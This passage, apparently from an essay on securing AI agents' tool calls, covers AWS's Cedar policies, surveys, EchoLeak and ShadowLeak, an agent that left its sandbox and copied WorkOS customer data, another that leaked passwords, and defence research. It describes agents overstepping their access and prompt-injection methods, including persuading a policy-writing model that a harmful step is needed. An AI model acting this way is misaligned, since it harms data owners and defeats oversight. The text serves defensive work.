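AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a product that can examine the arguments of an agent's tool calls. The product became generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, and a policy engine checks each call against the company's rules before the gateway lets it through. AWS puts the check there because it assumes, as does much of the work on this subject, that the model can't be trusted. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS's engineers advise customers to "treat the LLM as an untrusted actor".

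Once a company attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would always block. Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language. A rule for the payments agent might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"pay",
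  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("department") &&
  principal.getTag("department") == "accounts" &&
  context.input.amount <= 3000
};
```

The department comes from the clerk's token, which the model can't alter. The amount comes from the model's tool call and could be any value, so the rule limits it.

The rest of the payments policy is harder to express. Cedar leaves out stateful operations to let software analyse the rules, so the weekly total would need a separate counter, as with Progent. The rules documented in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* use the user's identity and the tool's inputs, and don't look up data in other systems. The company would probably build both checks into `pay`, which could accept a supplier number instead of an account number and look up the account in the register.

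Cedar is better at catching mistakes in the rules. AWS gives the example of a rule that allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition goods. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200. The rule now has an extra condition and looks stricter, but it allows a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked. Cedar's analysis tool reports that the new version is more permissive. This is valuable when a language model drafts the rules from plain English, as AgentCore allows. But the tool can't detect that somebody typed 30,000 where the company meant 3,000, because both rules are consistent.

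A script could also bypass the gateway, which checks only the calls that pass through it. So a company needs a service like Entra to identify the caller, a policy engine to check the call, and a sandbox to block routes around the gateway.

### What companies actually do

In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

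Illumio probably sponsored the survey, since one of its vice-presidents interprets the results in Zorz's article. The company sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if readers conclude that agents have too much access.

The 70% figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because it would include a company that stopped requiring approval for just one kind of harmless action. In a survey by another security company, Darktrace, only 14% of security professionals let AI act independently in their security operations, and 70% required a person's approval. The two surveys asked about different work, so both could be right.

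Most of Zorz's respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they had to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which ranked last, while instructions and constraints built into the AI itself ranked near the top. Many companies say they believe in permissions but rely on the model's behaviour.

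Three quarters of the organisations had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, and in about a quarter an agent took an action that nobody had approved. TechInformed reports a higher figure from a survey of 202 decision-makers at large organisations, which the research firm EMA prepared for Cequence, a security vendor. In that survey, 65% said an agent had gone beyond its intended scope or access. For 29% this had a measurable effect, and the other 36% caught it in time. All these surveys rely on what respondents remember and choose to admit, and companies that can't audit their agents will have missed some cases.

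Poor auditing sometimes results from the platform rather than the customer. Microsoft Graph is the service through which programs reach a company's mail, files and calendars, and its activity logs don't separate agents from other callers. Microsoft says an agent appears there as an application or, if it has its own user account, as a user. An investigator has to match the entries with a separate sign-in log to find out which came from agents.

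### EchoLeak

In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and email. Aim Security, which discovered the flaw (CVE-2025-32711), called it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an email that led Copilot to disclose company data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5. Microsoft has fixed the flaw and knows of no attack on a customer.

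*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the attack into four parts, and breaking any one of them would have stopped it:

| What the leak needed | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| An outsider's email among the texts Copilot reads | Leaving outside mail out when Copilot answers from internal files |
| Access to the organisation's content | Narrower reading rights, though wide reading is much of what customers pay for |
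| A model that obeys text in an email | Training and filters, which make this less likely |
| A way for data to leave | Blocking requests to addresses that the company hasn't approved |

A limit on outbound connections would have interfered least with the assistant's work, because an assistant rarely needs to contact an unknown address to answer a question about office files. Copilot works within the user's own access rights, but that would not have helped, since the user was entitled to read the files. The system lacked a separate permission for sending the data out.

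A customer may not be able to limit an agent's outgoing requests without the supplier's help. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a since-fixed flaw in OpenAI's Deep Research that arose when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network and computers might not have seen it. When an agent runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier has to enforce the limit, and the customer should ask about it before buying.

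### Two failures without an attacker

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant doing a routine code review. When it couldn't find its configuration file, it read all the environment variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. It had also repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions.

As with other honest tasks, refusal training was little help here. A rule against outside email wouldn't have helped either if the passwords were already in the agent's output. Restricting access to the credentials would have helped. If a proxy had held them, as in Claude Code's cloud version, the assistant could have read every environment variable without finding a live password. This case also shows a weakness in MCP's advice that local connectors take credentials from the environment, which is where this assistant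 found them.

In the other case, the agent came from outside the company that lost data. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that an agent entered an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which makes infrastructure for software developers. According to a researcher who came forward, the agent had been running cybersecurity tests and had left its sandbox by accident. It first reached the tool on 25 October and retrieved customer records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed the unusual number of queries that day and removed public access to the tool.

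The researcher's sandbox should have contained the agent, but WorkOS couldn't control the sandbox, and a policy for its own agents wouldn't have applied to someone else's. WorkOS needed permissions on the tool and the data. A login requirement would probably have kept the agent out, and a daily cap on records would have reduced the loss once it was in. The payments policy, for example, caps supplier lookups at 60 a week, which would stop anyone from copying the whole register of 128 suppliers in one night.

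*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, such as the database deletion at PocketOS. The count can't show how common such failures are without the number of agents that ran safely, but it does show that a company can't treat permissions only as a defence against attackers.

### Models as possible insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat every frontier model as an insider risk, the term for harm from people who already have access. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, whether or not it is malicious. Companies already give staff individual identities, limit their rights and log their actions. Nadella wants them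 to do the same with models, to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

Several of Nadella's seven principles match safeguards that the payments company already uses, such as controls outside the model and a ban on any model checking its own work. Others add a tamper-proof, human-readable record of every meaningful action, which half of Zorz's respondents couldn't produce, and a way for an authorised person to stop a model mid-task.

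Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compares an AI agent to a brilliant analyst. A company doesn't give the analyst signing rights on its main account, because different people decide how capable an employee is and what that employee may do, but many companies make both decisions about an agent with one click.

The threat of being fired or imprisoned for theft lets companies give clerks more access than they strictly need. That threat doesn't deter an agent, so a company shouldn't simply give an agent the same rights as the employee it replaces. But an agent is easier to confine than a person, because it can work with permissions that expire every ten minutes and a record of every file it opens, which few employees would tolerate.

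A month before Nadella's article, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document is expected to guide the company's models from 2027. The trade magazine THE Journal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

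The code sets out how models should behave, while Nadella asks companies to prepare for models that behave badly. Microsoft can do both without contradiction, but a customer can verify only the controls. Although Microsoft sells many of the products that Nadella's advice would require, the argument doesn't depend on whose products a company buys.

Official bodies have reached similar conclusions. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, which leaves limits on the agent's tools as the dependable safeguard. In October, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that agents still undergoing research or evaluation had read confidential files at several Indian businesses (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential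 Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026), the businesses didn't notice, and the cases became known because the model providers disclosed them.

Financial regulators expect a named person to answer for what AI does, according to Raghu Nandakumara, the Illumio vice-president in Zorz's article. He cites the UK's rules for senior managers and Australia's regulator, APRA. Entra's sponsor field could hold that name, but many companies would struggle to fill it in. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 15% of organisations said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

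### Whether narrow permissions defeat the purpose

Strict permissions require a company to specify what an agent will do, which conflicts with a main reason for buying agents: they can handle work that nobody has spelled out. AWS accepts part of this objection. Its engineers write that a fixed workflow defeats the purpose of using a language model and constant human approval gives up the agent's autonomy. They argue that firm outer limits make it reasonable to let the agent work freely inside them.

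That reply works for the payments agent. The agent is useful because it pays 40 routine invoices a week, and the rules about registered accounts and weekly totals don't interfere with nearly all of that work. The earlier benchmark results also support the reply. Progent's checks on arguments barely reduced the number of completed tasks, whereas CaMeL's data rules cut it by about half. If tight controls have made a company's agent useless, the company may have chosen the wrong kind of control.

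An office assistant like Copilot is a harder case because its value depends on reading widely, so cutting its reading rights would reduce both the danger and the value. The company can still restrict what data leaves its systems, as the EchoLeak example suggests, and accept that the assistant may sometimes show a user a misleading answer.

The objection is strongest for agents that repair live systems. Roughly three in ten organisations in Zorz's survey would let an agent change a production environment with nobody checking its work. An agent that has to fix an unknown fault at 3 a.m. may need almost any permission, and a narrow policy could prolong the outage. The company is choosing between a slower repair and a larger possible disaster. It could give the agent broad rights over anything that can be restored and require it to wake an engineer for the rest, but some repairs would then have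 to wait.

In most other cases the obstacle is the effort of writing the rules. Nandakumara observes that companies plan to tighten an agent's access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". One reason may be that an unneeded permission may go unnoticed until the agent misuses it, whereas a missing one causes an error that somebody will see the same day and can fix by adding the permission.

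This favours starting with few permissions. A company whose agent already has many could record which ones it uses for four weeks and remove the others. This would remove some permissions the agent still needs, since a task done once a year has only about an 8% chance of falling within those four weeks. The accounts department might then find in December that the agent can't open last year's contracts, and an administrator would have to restore the access.

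## The failures that remain, compared across designs

If the payments company could use only one of the six kinds of safeguard, its choice would depend on which failure it feared most. The table below covers each safeguard on its own, as applied to the payments agent in earlier sections. For example, "scoped permissions" means the original payments policy, and "reversible actions" means the 24-hour payment queue and the archive for deleted records.

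"Prevented" means the failure can't happen while the safeguard works as designed. "Limited" means the safeguard makes the harm smaller or less likely, and "untouched" means it makes little or no difference. Stopping a failure doesn't count if the safeguard also stops the agent's legitimate work, since switching the agent off would do the same.

| Failure | Scoped permissions | Separate models | Data labels | Sandbox | Approval gate | Reversible actions |
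|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice contains a false account number or amount | Limited | Untouched | Limited | Untouched | Limited | Limited |
| The clerk tells the agent to obey an untrusted file | Limited | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Limited | Limited |
| Permitted steps combine into harm | Limited | Limited | Limited | Untouched | Limited | Limited |
| Information leaks through a side channel | Untouched | Untouched | Limited | Limited | Untouched | Untouched |
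| The written policy is wrong or too broad | Untouched | Limited | Untouched | Untouched | Limited | Limited |
| Someone misleads the approver | Limited | Untouched | Limited | Untouched | Untouched | Limited |
| The model misuses its rights, for example by paying a bill twice | Limited | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Limited | Limited |
| The supplier ledger reaches a stranger | Prevented | Limited | Prevented | Untouched | Limited | Untouched |

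Only two of the 48 cells are marked "prevented", and both concern the ledger. That is fortunate, because the company can't undo that loss. This kind of failure is also common. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven real attacks on agents, and poor control over where information could go contributed to all of them.

The sandbox column looks bad because all six of the agent's tools work through addresses that the sandbox has to allow. For an agent that runs its own scripts, several of those cells would change to "limited".

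### Cells that are open to argument

**False values.** Permissions and labels both block the fraudster's account number. They are rated only "limited" because the amount has to come from the invoice, so a dishonest supplier can still inflate it. *ROPE* (2026) describes a system that identifies the parameters through which a false value could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment, and checks the origin of each one before a call goes ahead.

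**Side channels.** A side channel is an indirect route by which information escapes, such as the timing or order of individually allowed actions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt add error messages and the use of computing resources, and exclude all of these from their theorem. Labels can cover some side channels, including a program's choice of branch, but LLMbda's proof leaves out timing. A sandbox helps a little by limiting how many outsiders can observe the agent, but suppliers can always see when they are paid.

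**Misled approvers.** A clerk who wrongly endorses the forged invoice can cause a bad payment, but labels still protect the ledger because endorsing untrusted data doesn't make the ledger less secret. The permissions policy's weekly limit also still applies, whatever the clerk approves. The policy would fail more badly if the fraudster persuaded somebody to add a new account to the register.

Labels don't stop the model from misusing its rights, for example by paying the same bill twice. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sapien* that label systems automatically approve any action that untrusted data hasn't influenced. People can misuse their rights too. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt note that an attacker may simply use existing authority.

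**The ledger.** Using separate models would stop the theft in the original example, because a hidden instruction can't add a step that sends email to the payments program. But if the clerk asked the agent to send the ledger to an auditor whose address was in an email, the reader model could return the fraudster's address instead. Holding outgoing mail for a day counts here as a form of approval, because sent mail can't be undone.

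### Permitted steps that combine into harm

The payments policy lets the agent look up 60 suppliers a week and email anyone in the company. In three weeks, the agent could look up all 128 suppliers and send their details to a colleague who has no right to see the supplier register. Each call would pass its check, but together they would leave an unprotected copy of the register in that colleague's mailbox.

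A label listing who may read each record would block those emails, as long as the label persisted from week to week. It wouldn't block a series of small overpayments to a registered supplier, because they reveal nothing secret. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, lists combinations of individually permitted flows among CaMeL's remaining weaknesses. *ToolGuardian* (2026) concludes that software has to check how actions combine, as well as whether each one is acceptable.

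The software needs a record of earlier steps to tell an honest payment from one directed by an attacker. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two recorded runs in which an agent reads the inbox, fetches past transactions and sends money. The final call looks equally normal in both, but the payee appears in the past transactions in the honest run, while in the other the payee's account number appears only in an attacker's email.

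They tested a rule that flags transfers to unfamiliar payees, using recorded banking runs from AgentDojo:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Flag only transfers to unfamiliar payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it rests on 25 honest runs. The rule also depends on a trustworthy history. Text planted in the agent's data made the attacker look like a known payee in 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. The problem disappeared when the rule counted only answers to lookups the agent had made. The payments company avoids this weakness by keeping its register where neither the agent nor its correspondents can edit it.

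General rules about risky actions do less well. Kekatos and colleagues replayed 483 attacks made up of ordinary-looking steps, and rules such as "no deletion without prior approval" flagged the harmful last step in 71.8% of them. The same kind of rules also flagged 29.3% of benign AgentDojo runs. Those recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flag every action of a risky type.

Sapien, a policy engine from Google, generates a policy for each task that defines the allowed sequences of calls. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first read the transactions, and the recipient and amount of the refund must both appear in them.

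Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien in a way that fits the idea of reachable harm. They assumed an attacker already controlled the model, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and software tasks, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, while a simple list of allowed tools ruled out 32.4%. On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93 to 95%, depending on the model, compared with 83 to 87% for the list.

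The gap is wider on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs. Even with Sapien, about a third of those attacks remained possible, so permissions are rated only "limited" in this row.

### A payment dictated by a file

Suppose the clerk tells the agent to open `month_end.txt` on the shared drive and make the payment it describes. The file normally gives an amount, the name of a cleaning company and an account number. This month, the fraudster has got into the drive and replaced the account number.

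Both successful attacks on Randori, the agent built in LLMbda, were of this kind. Garby and colleagues call them semantic because the agent could recognize the request as suspicious only from the file's wording. A label check could stop them only by blocking the agent from acting on all untrusted files, including genuine ones.

A label records where text came from. The genuine instruction and the forged one come from the same file, so they have the same label. Any rule that considers only the label and the clerk's request must therefore allow both or block both. A record of authorship could separate the two identical invoices in the earlier proof because their authors differed, but here the text differs and the recorded origin is the same. Reading the file more carefully may not help either, since a new account number looks much like an old one.

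A more detailed record would solve some cases. If the drive recorded who wrote each version, and only the finance director could order such payments, the software could reject a version written by anyone else. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt similarly argue that when a user writes a document and then asks an agent to follow it, the task can be secure if no attacker can write to the document, whatever the text looks like.

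But the genuine author is often an outsider too. If the file is a bill, neither the cleaning company nor the fraudster has authority over the account of the company being billed, and a perfect record would show only which outsider wrote it.

The clerk's decision to rely on the file justifies the payment. Garby and colleagues say that an endorsement records this trust but "does not manufacture it". If the user tells the agent to follow a to-do list, Sapien treats the list as part of the user's request. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can edit the list doesn't need prompt injection, because they can add a task.

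Garby and colleagues find related failures in other systems. In CaMeL's original evaluation, one of the two successful attacks was the same kind of payment directed by a file, which CaMeL's developers consider outside its scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring counted that as a successful attack. The same scoring quirk explains the only failure of a system called TACIT and one of the successful attacks that FIDES's developers discounted.

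Garby and colleagues take this agreement among four systems as a sign of the limit of information-flow defences. The evidence is a little weaker than that suggests, because only LLMbda and CaMeL share the file-directed payment, while the other cases concern text that an agent repeats. But the argument about labels doesn't depend on how many systems share a failure, and it applies to any system that uses a file's origin to decide whether to obey it.

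Many ordinary tasks have the same structure. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, give the example of reading an email and adding any meeting request to the calendar. They consider such tasks the deepest open problem in the field because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

Separate models don't help, because the fraudster controls any payee and amount that the program takes from the file. The company can limit the harm by changing the task so that the clerk names the supplier, the register provides the account number and the file supplies only the amount. The fraudster could then cause at most an overpayment to the cleaning company.

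### When the policy is wrong

A policy engine enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what people intended, and that checking this is an open research problem.

Small mistakes can make a policy too loose. In one of Sapien's policies, the rule for changing a scheduled payment fixed which payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient. In another, a misspelled parameter name left the real parameter without any limit. Loose policies like these accounted for 16% of the attacks that remained possible on Toolathlon, but only 1.8% on AgentDojo.

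Labels and sandboxes don't solve this problem because they also depend on written rules. Narisetty and colleagues note that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if somebody forgets to label it. An approver or a payment queue can catch a mistake that the policy's author didn't foresee, so those columns are marked "limited". Separate models also help, because a hidden instruction can't add a step to the program even if the policy would allow that step.

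An attacker may also try to influence the policy. Narisetty and colleagues tested this by telling the model that updates Progent's policies that a harmful action was a necessary part of the task. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for standard attacks on Progent and 25.8% for standard attacks without it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and one style of attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. The researchers have not tested an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows.

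### Harm in the answer itself

All six safeguards act on what an agent does with its tools. When the agent answers the clerk, the model writes text and the loop ends without a tool call, so a permission check has nothing to block. Suppose the clerk asks whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine, and the agent wrongly says they are. The clerk then asks the finance director to update the register, and the company pays the fraudster through its normal payment process.

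This gap shows up in tests. One of the attacker's goals in AgentDojo is just to make the agent output a particular sentence, and that goal alone accounts for 36% of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out. Kekatos and colleagues found a similar limit on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that includes privacy leaks and unsafe advice. Their rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones.

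Sometimes the user wants harmful text, as when an authorised employee might ask the agent to draft a scam email or explain how to make a weapon. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien doesn't judge whether a request is harmful, and leave that to the model's safety training and to content filters.

Permissions can still reduce the harm from some answers. If the agent can't open the ledger, it can't quote it to an employee who shouldn't see it. But a file permission can't remove what the model learned in training or stop it from stating something false. Refusals and filters remain the main defence against these harms, even though they sometimes fail. Phoning the supplier before any change to its bank details can still prevent a false answer from leading to a wrong payment.

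### What a smaller limit is worth

A rough calculation shows how much a limit can reduce the harm that does go through tools. If, as before, the agent reads one hostile document a week and each has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.002)^52, or about 9.9%.

Suppose also that a success takes all the money the agent can reach, and that the company notices within a week and stops any further losses that year. The expected loss then depends on the rules for `pay`:

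| Rules for `pay` | Loss from a success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | €900,000 | About €89,000 |
| Weekly limit | €120,000 | About €11,900 |
| Weekly limit, registered payees only, 90% of the money returned | €12,000 | About €1,190 |

The first figure is slightly lower than the earlier estimate of €93,600 because that estimate counted every success separately, even though a fraudster can't empty the same account twice.

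The weekly limit cuts the expected loss by a factor of 7.5 without making the model more reliable. This reduction assumes that someone notices the theft within a week. If the theft continued for three weeks, a successful attack would cost €360,000 and the expected loss would be about €35,600.

With only a weekly limit, the fraudster could receive €120,000 and disappear. If payees are also restricted, the money can go only to the company's own suppliers. The 90% in the table is a guess about how much they would return. The calculation ignores that an outsider would also have much less reason to attack.

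The 9.9% figure depends on the weekly attempts being independent and equally likely to succeed. In the earlier example of concentrated weaknesses, attacks had a 6% chance of success in one task out of 30 and no chance in the others. If each company's agent did only one of those tasks, 29 companies in 30 would be safe from these attacks, and the other would have a 96% chance of a breach within a year.

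That company's expected loss would be about €864,000 with no rules and €115,000 with the weekly limit. If it also restricted payees and recovered 90% of the money, its expected loss would be about €11,500. A company can set both rules without knowing whether its agent does the vulnerable task.
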